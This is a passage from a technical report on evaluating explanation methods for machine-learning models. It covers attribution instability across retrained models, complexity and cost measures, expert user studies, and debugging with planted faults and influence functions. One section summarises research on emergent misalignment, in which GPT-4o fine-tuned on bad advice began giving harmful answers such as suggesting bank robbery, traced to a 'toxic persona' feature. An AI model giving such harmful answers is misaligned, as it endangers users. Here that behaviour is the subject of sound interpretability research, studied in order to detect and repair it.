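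Disagreement is informative when two methods should give the same answer. Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so if they fill in missing features from the same records, they should differ only by sampling noise. A larger difference points to a mistake in the set-up. Disagreement between methods for finding circuits is harder to interpret. EAP-IG and RelP select largely different components for the same task, although both are meant to find the components responsible for it.

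### Retrained models

A neural network's initial weights are random, and so is the order of its training data, so two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate but rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. It is closely related to the problem of several explanations fitting the same records, except that here each explanation may be true of a different model.

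Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness and compared the attributions of models that predicted the same class for the same input. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between attributions more than changing the order of the data did. On two image datasets, the sources differed less in their effect. Including less accurate models also had little effect on the overlap for these image datasets, so comparing only the most accurate models would not have made their explanations agree.

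*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) gives figures for text models that differed only in their initial weights. For the ordinary models, the lists of the top 25% of words shared 33% to 44% of their combined entries, so any two lists had about half to three fifths of their words in common. The lists of trained and untrained models shared about 28% to 43%.

Testers often use Spearman's rank correlation for whole rankings of n features, where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks:

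rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation can hide the change that matters most, which is a change in the top feature. If two models rank ten features identically except that the first two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.99, but someone who reports only the most important feature would name a different one for each model. The flip rate avoids this problem because it is calculated for one pair of features at a time. It is the share of models that rank the pair in the less common order, so it is at most 50%.

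*The Attribution Impossibility* simulates how this can affect loan applicants. The researchers trained 25 equally plausible models on artificial data with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of 6,602 applicants who were turned down, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on the model.

### Why no ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that better software cannot remove this instability. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

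- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to all equally good models.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.

The proof needs one premise, that two equally good models, f and g, rank some pair of correlated features in opposite ways. It then takes five steps:

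1. By the premise, j has the larger attribution in f, and k has the larger attribution in g.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it is j.
3. A stable ranking must also put j first for g.
4. A ranking that is faithful to g must put k first.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. If the ranking had put k first in step 2, the same contradiction would arise with f.

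In a building where smoke and heat always occur together, one alarm could use only the smoke sensor and another only the heat sensor, and both would have perfect records. Any ranking that puts one sensor above the other is wrong about one of the alarms, and a tie is not a complete ranking.

The proof is correct, and the researchers also checked it by computer. The result is less surprising than the word "impossibility" makes it sound, because it amounts to showing that one ranking cannot describe two different models. Its practical importance depends on how often its premise holds, and correlation between features is not enough to ensure that it does. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of 2%, because one of the features was clearly more important. On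 a set of 32,581 real loans, none of the three most correlated pairs was unstable.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

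The paper calls 68% a conservative figure because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But the figure is also biased upward, because some pairs with lower flip rates cross the threshold by luck. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so. If a dataset has 30 such pairs and they behave independently, the chance that at least one crosses is about 90%. The survey is good evidence that most datasets with many features contain some pair that nobody should rank from a single model, but it does not show that most of the ranking is unreliable.

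### Why boosted trees exaggerate differences

Boosted trees can make two nearly interchangeable features look very different. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, so the feature that the first tree happens to use takes over whatever the two features have in common. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) names the effect in its title. If the features have a correlation of ρ, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variance is left once the first is known. From this, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives the ratio

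attribution of the first feature / attribution of the second = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.8 the ratio is 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. If a model divided 100 splits between the two features, the first would get about 74 and the second about 26, but another training run could reverse these numbers.

The formula predicts the size of the effect poorly. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the researchers measured 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. Random forests avoid most of the effect because their trees do not build on one another, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

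### Averaging over many models

The researchers' remedy, which they call DASH, gives up complete rankings. A developer trains M models with different random seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results over the models. Features that are interchangeable end up with nearly equal averages. To decide whether to report a tie, the developer calculates

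Z = |average difference between the two attributions| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

and treats the features as tied if Z is below 1.96. Suppose 25 models give an average difference of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Z is then 0.04 / 0.04 = 1, so the features are tied.

The paper recommends at least 25 models. On artificial data, this reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The number needed for a flip rate of 5% depends on the pair:

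M = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference / average difference)²

If the average difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the most unstable breast cancer pair, the average difference is 0.15 times the standard deviation, and the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, this pair still had a flip rate of 29.8%.

The paper reports that the flips disappeared with 50 models and that averaging had found the true order. The second claim is doubtful because the researchers had only 50 models, so if every average of 50 used the same models, no flip was possible. Z for this pair would also be only about 1.1 with 50 models, so the two features should count as tied by the paper's own test.

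A more basic problem is that an average over many models does not explain the one in use. In the building with two alarms, the average gives smoke and heat 0.5 each, which is wrong for both alarms. An inspector could not learn from it whether the alarm on the wall will detect smoke without heat. For debugging, the paper accepts this point and recommends the single model's SHAP values, with a warning about their instability.

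It nevertheless recommends averaged explanations for credit refusals, where they are hard to defend. A refusal notice has to give the lender's actual reasons, but 24 of the 25 models in the average did not score the applicant. If using a different model changes the reason, the notice should change too.

A lender who wants stable reasons could change the system instead of the explanation and base each decision on the average score of all 25 models. Shapley values are linear, so the Shapley values of the average score are the averages of the models' Shapley values, as long as the software fills in missing features in the same way. For an alarm that averages the smoke alarm and the heat alarm, Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 are exactly right. This equality holds for the signed values of a single decision but not for DASH's averages of absolute values. Using the average score also requires running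 25 models for every decision. Apicella and colleagues also suggest combining the predictions of several good models. They want any averaged attribution to be reported with its standard deviation, or with the share of models that rank the feature in their top k, so that the average does not hide disagreement.

### When to require stability under retraining

Claims about the data or the training process should rest on explanations that are stable under retraining. If a medical researcher reports that one measurement of cell nuclei predicts cancer better than another, that ranking should hold when the model is retrained with a new random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* found flip rates between 28% and 48% for four pairs of breast cancer features that published studies had ranked. The same requirement makes sense for a developer who is deciding which data to keep collecting, and for an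 assessor who approves a system that its owner retrains every month. If the assessor's report names the features the system relies on, it should name only those that remain important across several training runs, and list interchangeable features as a group.

Requiring explanations to stay the same across training runs is wrong for anyone who investigates a particular model. After an accident, an engineer needs to know what the model in the car relied on, not what another training run might have produced. A developer who retrains an X-ray classifier to stop it from using the word "portable" needs the heat map to change if the repair worked.

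The paper argues that a SHAP-based fairness audit is a coin toss if a postcode, or another stand-in for a protected characteristic, is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. This is true when two auditors each train their own copy of the model. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model should get the same SHAP ranking apart from sampling noise. If that model relies on the postcode, this affects the people it scores, regardless of what other models would have done. The auditors should judge the deployed model on its own behaviour, and test several retrained versions only if they also have to approve future ones.

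## Complexity and cost of explanations

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still too long to read or too costly to produce. In this section, "complexity" means the burden on the reader, and "cost" means computing time, money and labour. The Fraunhofer catalog instead uses "complexity" to mean only the cost of producing an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish the size of an explanation ("parsimony") from the effort of computing it ("efficiency"), and the two can conflict. A program searching for a two-condition rule may query the model thousands of times. A gradient takes one pass back through the network, but returns 50,176 numbers for a picture 224 pixels square.

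### Measuring the burden on the reader

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of features an explanation names. It doesn't distinguish an attribution dominated by one feature from one spread evenly over many. Entropy does:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (sum of all |φ|)

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and pᵢ is its share of the total. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, use a similar measure, the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For four features, the measures give:

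| Attributions | Features named | Entropy in bits | Sum / root of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the large attribution adds 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.36 to the entropy, and each small one adds 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is 2.6 for the second row and 4 for the third.

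Low complexity alone does not make an explanation good, since a method that always names the first feature has an entropy of 0 and is useless. Software can also make an explanation look simpler by hiding most of it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed analysts only the four largest attributions, although one of their datasets had 54 features. If the top four each made up 10% of the total attribution and the other fifty 1.2% each, the analyst would see 40% of the total. An extra bar for "all other features" would show the remaining 60%.

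The usual measure of complexity is the number of conditions for rules and the number of nodes and arrows for graphs. These counts depend on whether the explanation covers one decision or the whole model. In a decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions before every answer, ten conditions explain one decision, but the whole tree has 1,024 endpoints. Counting only a graph's nodes can understate its complexity, because a circuit of 200 neurons can have up to 19,900 connections.

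### What a shorter explanation gives up

The fire alarm whose score is the larger of its smoke and heat readings shows how fidelity rises with complexity. Suppose an expert fits a linear surrogate to the four on-off cases with equal weights, and allows it one more term each time:

| Terms allowed | Best surrogate | Variance explained | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0% | 0.75 |
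| Smoke | 0.5 + 0.5 × smoke | 33% | 0.5 |
| Smoke and heat | 0.25 + 0.5 × smoke + 0.5 × heat | 67% | 0.25 |
| Smoke, heat and their product | smoke + heat − smoke × heat | 100% | 0 |

Each term adds the same amount for this alarm, but not for every alarm. If an alarm sounds only when exactly one sensor is on, a surrogate with only the smoke term explains nothing, and adding heat doesn't help. Adding the product of the two then explains everything. An expert who stops adding terms once the gains become small would therefore stop before reaching the product.

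The form of an explanation matters as much as its length. The rule "the alarm is silent only when both sensors are off" is exact for all four combinations of sensor states and needs just two conditions. When a short surrogate fits badly, it makes sense to try a different form of explanation before allowing a longer one.

### What theory says about simple explanations

*The Limits of AI Explainability* needs only three steps to prove that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some input. Let K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of the model f, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and let K(g) be the same for the explanation g. Assume that K(g) is smaller than K(f):

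1. Suppose g gives the same output as f for every input.
2. The shortest program for g then also computes f.
3. K(f) therefore cannot be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. K(f) depends on what the model does, not on how many weights it has. For example, a network with a million weights that has learned to return the larger of two readings has an exact one-line explanation. No general procedure can calculate K(f), so an assessor cannot use the theorem to find out whether a particular network has a short exact explanation. The theorem also does not apply directly to a list of attributions, which is not a function from inputs to outputs.

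A second result concerns approximate explanations of models whose score cannot change faster than a set rate. One can explain such a model approximately by dividing the input space into small cubes and listing one score for each. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the score changes no faster than the input, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the paper's construction needs 64 cubes for two features and about 1.1 trillion for ten. The paper concludes that models with many features are especially hard to explain. But the construction shows only that a list of this length is sufficient, and many models can be explained with far less. For example, the maximum of ten sensor readings meets the same conditions and can be described in one line.

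The paper also proves that, beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous one did, and offers this as support for choosing the simplest acceptable explanation. But the theorem holds simply because the error is zero at every length from K(f) up, so it gives no guidance about shorter explanations, which are the ones people read.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. They prove that, apart from small terms,

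model's average surprise at the right answer + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer

All three quantities are in bits. The surprise is low for a good model, and the complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. If the answers are complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation has to be long, and people cannot read or remember a very long text. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the behaviour that matters for the application, and that AI governance should assume they will always be incomplete.

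If the right answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 2,000 bits, the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters of ordinary text, which a person can read. An answer's complexity can hardly exceed its length, because writing the answer out is one way to describe it. The inequality therefore sets almost no minimum for a single yes-or-no decision, but it becomes demanding for long outputs such as images, or for a long series of decisions taken together. The advice to explain selected behaviour is sound for a large language model, but the theorem does not justify a vague explanation of a loan decision.

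### The cost of producing an explanation

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of n features, or 1,048,576 sets for 20 features. At one millisecond per score, one explanation takes about 17 minutes. Filling in missing features from 100 background records increases that to about 29 hours. For the dataset with 54 features, a computer that calculated a million scores per second would take about 570 years.

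Sampling saves most of this time. Stradiotti and colleagues used Kernel SHAP with only 100 samples per explanation, but halving the random error takes four times as many. TreeSHAP avoids this for models made of decision trees. It follows the branches of each tree and keeps track of all the sets at once, so the number of steps grows roughly with

trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, this is about 230,000 simple steps, however many features the data have.

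Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead do most of the computation in advance. They train a neural network to predict the Shapley values, so each new explanation takes only one pass through the network. This is fast enough for payment systems that must respond within milliseconds. The accuracy depends on how the Shapley values treat missing features. When missing features were set to zero, the network's top feature matched that of a slower Kernel SHAP calculation about 90% of the time. The figure was 63% for the conditional version, which uses similar records, and 53% for a version based on counterfactuals.

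Explaining a model's internal computation takes a lot of compute up front. In Gemma-2-2B, each layer's activations for one token consist of 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer has about 75 million weights. Autoencoders for all 26 layers have nearly 2 billion weights in total, compared with 2.6 billion in the model itself. Developers also have to run the model on a large amount of text to collect activations for training. Once the autoencoders are trained, finding the active features for a new input takes little compute.

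Much of the work of analysing circuits has to be repeated for every new question. The lowest neuron count Li and Subramani gave for any model was 229,376. Ablating that many neurons one at a time, at 50 milliseconds per run, takes more than three hours for a single prompt. Gradient estimates reduce this to a few runs, and human labour then takes up most of the time. In 2025, Anthropic put that labour at a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 100 prompts would take 300 hours.

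### How much time is available

Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to check in particular whether an explanation is needed in real time. During operation, an explanation is useful only if it arrives before someone acts on the output. This time limit favours gradients, TreeSHAP or a network trained to predict attributions.

After an accident, engineers may have weeks to study one decision, so they can use methods that need a lot of computation. But they must be able to run the model exactly as it was, and they can't explain a car's reaction to a camera image that nobody saved. The catalog's requirements for auditability therefore include storing the model's parameters, inputs and outputs. If the model has random elements, the developer may also have to store the random seeds or the intermediate activations.

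In an audit, the total computing time depends on the number of cases. Two minutes per explanation is manageable for one decision, but 10,000 decisions would take a computer two weeks. Auditors can run a fast method on every case and a slower one on those that look suspicious. They should also run the slower method on some randomly chosen cases, because otherwise they would never use it on cases where the fast method misses a fault.

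### Whether experts understand explanations

The classic study of this question is *Interpreting Interpretability* by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). They observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company and then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each survey participant received a tutorial and saw plots from either SHAP or a tool that displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. About half saw manipulated plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

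Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis represented in the plot explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for the plot ranking features across the whole model. About half did not understand the plots at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. The manipulated plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready for deployment people thought it was.

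People read the GAM plots more accurately than the SHAP plots and with less mental effort. However, calculating SHAP values for the GAM was not computationally feasible, so the SHAP group saw explanations of a boosted-tree model instead. The two models were about equally accurate, but some of the difference between the groups may still come from the models.

A SHAP value is also easier to read than to interpret. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar values, or that a plot of many such values shows what would happen at another age. Both conclusions are safe for additive models such as GAMs, where a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone, but they can be wrong for other models.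 A single number can therefore have the lowest possible entropy and still require the reader to know a lot about the model.

Smaller findings are consistent with this. *FINCH* (2025) studied a tool that shows how features act together. Its participants were experienced in machine learning and knew SHAP well, but all of them struggled with the display of interactions, and three eventually felt they understood it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied explanations under the EU's data protection law. One expert said SHAP explanations make the model understandable, while two others considered them potentially misleading.

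The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is larger and measures decisions as well as opinions. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was a risk. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but with three of them the odds of reporting higher confidence were 49% to 58% greater than without an explanation.

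The odds that participants called the version with the most concentrated attributions clear were 32% lower than average. This is evidence against using entropy or similar measures instead of asking people. It does not show that longer explanations are better, because the screen displayed four features in every version. The participants were also judging cases rather than the model, which makes them users even if they know machine learning well. An auditor with a different task might gain more from the same explanations.

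### How much complexity experts can bear

The survey by Kaur and colleagues partly supports Biecek and Samek's view that experts can cope with long, technical explanations. People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experts also have more time than users. Participants spent about 44 minutes on the survey, while an audit can last for weeks.

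But the same survey shows that we cannot assume experts understand an explanation because of their job. The plots were short and the participants had a tutorial, yet very few could say what the numbers meant. Shorter plots would not have solved that problem, because even two numbers may mislead an expert who does not know what they measure. An expert who knows exactly what they measure can probably handle a hundred, given time and a way to sort and filter them.

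Asking experts whether an explanation helped them is a weak test of their understanding. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) asked 37 practitioners how far highlighted parts of the input helped them understand a model's output. Their answers show whether they found the explanation helpful, but people may find a wrong explanation helpful too. The catalog requires tests with people whose qualifications roughly match those of the intended readers. These tests should include questions with a correct answer. For example, a tester can show auditors an alarm's Shapley values of 0.5 for smoke and 0.5 for heat, and ask what the score will be if one sensor fails. The correct answer is that the values do not determine the score, so an auditor who answers "0.5" has misread them.

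## Finding the causes of errors and systematic weaknesses

An expert who finds a wrong decision usually wants to know what caused it and whether other cases will go wrong in the same way. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird "dog". The training data may have contained birds with the wrong label, or only birds in front of a blue sky. Someone may have damaged the weights while loading the model. Or the photograph may be unlike anything in the training data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) groups faults by whether they lie in the training data, the model or the input. The researchers planted faults of each kind and checked which explanation methods revealed them.

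### Planted faults

Researchers planted a fault in a set of training pictures by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A small network trained on these pictures then labelled 97% of empty skies and forests with the matching animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. For each of 15 explanation methods, the researchers compared its heat maps of the pictures with its maps of the backgrounds alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, which suggests that all 15 methods revealed the fault.

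That comparison is lenient because a method gets a high score for being consistent with itself. When the maps were compared with a plain outline of the background instead, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. These two had done best in Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test. They may concentrate their attributions on so few pixels that their maps no longer resemble an outline.

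Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the correct label. Their similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This makes sense, since the bird is the most informative part of the picture whichever label the network has memorised.

To simulate a fault in the model, the researchers randomised the upper layers of a large photograph classifier. Guided backpropagation and several related methods returned almost the same maps as before, as they had in earlier null tests. To simulate a fault in the input, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked much like those of a network trained on clothing, with a similarity of 0.70, but the pixel rankings were uncorrelated. Someone looking only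 at the maps could easily miss a fault that comparing the pixel rankings would expose.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a model without a planted fault, the median rating was 4 when the heat maps were made with gradients or SmoothGrad, and 3 when they were made with integrated gradients.

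| Planted fault | Did the heat maps reveal it? | How the testers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds | Yes, with most methods | Unsure, with median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong training labels | No | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Randomised upper layers | Not with guided backpropagation and related methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Not to the eye | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

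The testers rejected most of the faulty models without needing the heat maps, because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that this might not happen in a task that testers know nothing about. The maps showed only one fault well, the misleading backgrounds, but the testers hesitated over that model and some still recommended it.

### Tracing an error to training examples

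If the fault lies in the training data, an expert can look for the examples responsible for it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. An influence function estimates how the error on one case would change if a developer removed one training example and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for a training example z and a case z′ as

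influence = (gradient of the error on z′) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the error on z)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average training error change as the weights change. A positive influence means that removing z would increase the error on z′.

The simplest possible model shows how this works. It returns one number, the average of its training labels, which are 2, 2, 2 and 6. The 6 is a typing error. The model returns 3, and the right answer for a new case is 2. If the error is half the squared difference, it is 0.5 for this case, H is 1, and the gradient of the error on the case is 1. Dividing the influence by the number of examples gives the predicted change:

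| Training label | Gradient | Influence | Predicted change in the error if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (each) | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 6 | −3 | −3 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

The influence function correctly identifies the typing error but predicts too large a fall from removing it, since an error of 0.5 cannot fall by 0.75. The formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, then scales that effect up in proportion to estimate what happens when the example is removed entirely.

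For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so no practical method computes it in full. TrackStar and K-FAC estimate a simplified version, and GradSim leaves it out. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks. Influence functions can also miss the effect of a group of training examples. If a training set contains ten copies of a wrong fact, removing one may change nothing because the other nine remain.

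Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three methods on small language models. They chose a property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and trained one model on data that included sentences with that property and another on data that left them out. Using only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. In models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best result was 86% for sentences like "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns, which an ordinary keyword search found every time.

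Tracing facts to their sources was also hard. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names from a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences that K-FAC found contained only one of the names. These sentences may still be relevant, because frequent mentions of Paris may make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. An expert looking for the document from which the model learned a fact may therefore get sentences that only made the answer more likely in general.

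The rankings in this test used the difference between a sentence's influence on a correct statement and its influence on an incorrect one. For reflexive pronouns, the influence on the correct statement alone was not enough. An expert who investigates a known error has both the wrong answer and the right one, so they can make the same comparison.

Tracing a model's output to its training documents is harder when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model made-up functions, which it could only have learned from the training documents about them. TRAK, another method based on gradients, recovered about 90% of these documents when each function had one, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search again did well, helped by the functions'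 unusual names.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the way these methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual training error also gives those tokens little weight once the model knows the fact, because

gradient of the usual error = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If p is 0.99 for the token that states the fact and 0.5 for an ordinary word, the factor is 50 times smaller for the token that matters. In one experiment with 50 documents per function, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The change is easy to make, though such a clean result probably owes something to the artificial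 facts.

### Testing a suspected cause

A heat map or a list of influential examples can only suggest a cause. To test it, the expert removes the suspected cause and checks whether the error goes away. The test needs a control, because almost any change to an input or a training set changes some decisions.

Suppose an X-ray model makes 100 wrong diagnoses on images that contain the word "portable". Covering the word corrects 70 of them, while covering an equally large patch elsewhere in the same images corrects 5. This difference would be strong evidence that the word caused most of the errors. If covering any patch corrected 60 of the diagnoses, the model would just be unstable.

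When the suspected cause is in the training data, removing it means retraining the model, and two training runs can differ by chance. The engineer should therefore train several models without the suspected examples and several without an equal number of random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, made this kind of comparison with four language models. They used influence functions to select the 2.5% of training examples predicted to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted.

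Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better than deleting the examples. When the new answers were refusals, the models refused more often, and more so than when the researchers rewrote random examples. Influence functions are therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. This result does not show that the original answers caused the original behaviour, and the deletion test gives little reason to think they did.

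A model may still rely on a suspected feature even if removing it doesn't change the output, because another feature can provide the same information. If an X-ray model can recognise a portable machine by either the word "portable" or a visible cable, the engineer has to cover both to see a change.

### A case from a language model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces an unexpected fault in much more detail. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting bank robbery to a user who asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect, so the bad advice passes the removal test for being the cause in the data.

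Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model. They ran 44 questions through the model before and after the training and took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether harmful answers appeared, and subtracted it from the faulty models' activations to see whether such answers disappeared. This left ten features. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

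The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of harmful answers. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the model began giving harmful answers once the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the field. The feature's activity had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the test for harmful answers.

A model that had started giving harmful answers because it was trained on insecure code gave them only 0.1% of the time after only 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. Since a lack of health advice had not caused the fault, a successful repair does not show what caused it.

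Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They picked 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them produced harmful answers when the researchers increased their activity. One raised the rate of harmful answers to 62%, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Features chosen at random from those that had also changed had almost no effect. The features that were best at producing the fault were not always good at removing it, so an expert should test for both effects.

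They then looked for the origin of the features. Out of a million web pages, those that activated the features most were often about villains, domination and manipulation. Vetter and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on the pages, and it did not hold up well. The rate of harmful answers never exceeded 4.6%, and at that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model turned the pages into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% under the same conditions.

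The content therefore contributes something, but the form of the text also matters. The experiment cannot establish where the features came from, because it added pages to a finished model instead of leaving them out of the original training. Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing budget to retrain the model without those pages.

### Clusters of heat maps

To find systematic weaknesses from explanations, an expert has to compare hundreds or thousands of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated most of this work for image classifiers:

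1. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heat map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link maps that resemble each other, and divide them into clusters with few links between them.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps form four entirely separate clusters, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. In practice one looks for a jump in size from one eigenvalue to the next.
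5. Have a person look at the clusters and work out what each one has in common.

Clustering the explanation maps for a classifier's decisions on photographs of horses produced four groups. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two groups highlighted a source tag in the corner of the image, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed in a widely used set of 9,963 images.

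Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by changing the images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the classifier's confidence in the label "horse". Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its label from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained for the same task ignored the tag but used a different shortcut. Its software padded photographs at the edges to make them square, and the network had learned to associate plain blue padding with aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this shortcut, and they found it only by clustering.

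### Spurious features that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps generally expose spurious features, as the famous horse example suggests. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three features to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They called a model spurious if adding the feature to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every feature.

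When the test images contained the tag, the heat maps of spurious models marked it reasonably well. On hand X-rays, these maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a perfect map. An expert who already suspects the tag can therefore use a heat map to check. But the maps of normal models also marked the tag, although those models did not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the map that would be right for a spurious model, so a bright tag is weak evidence that a model uses it until someone removes the tag and reruns the model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

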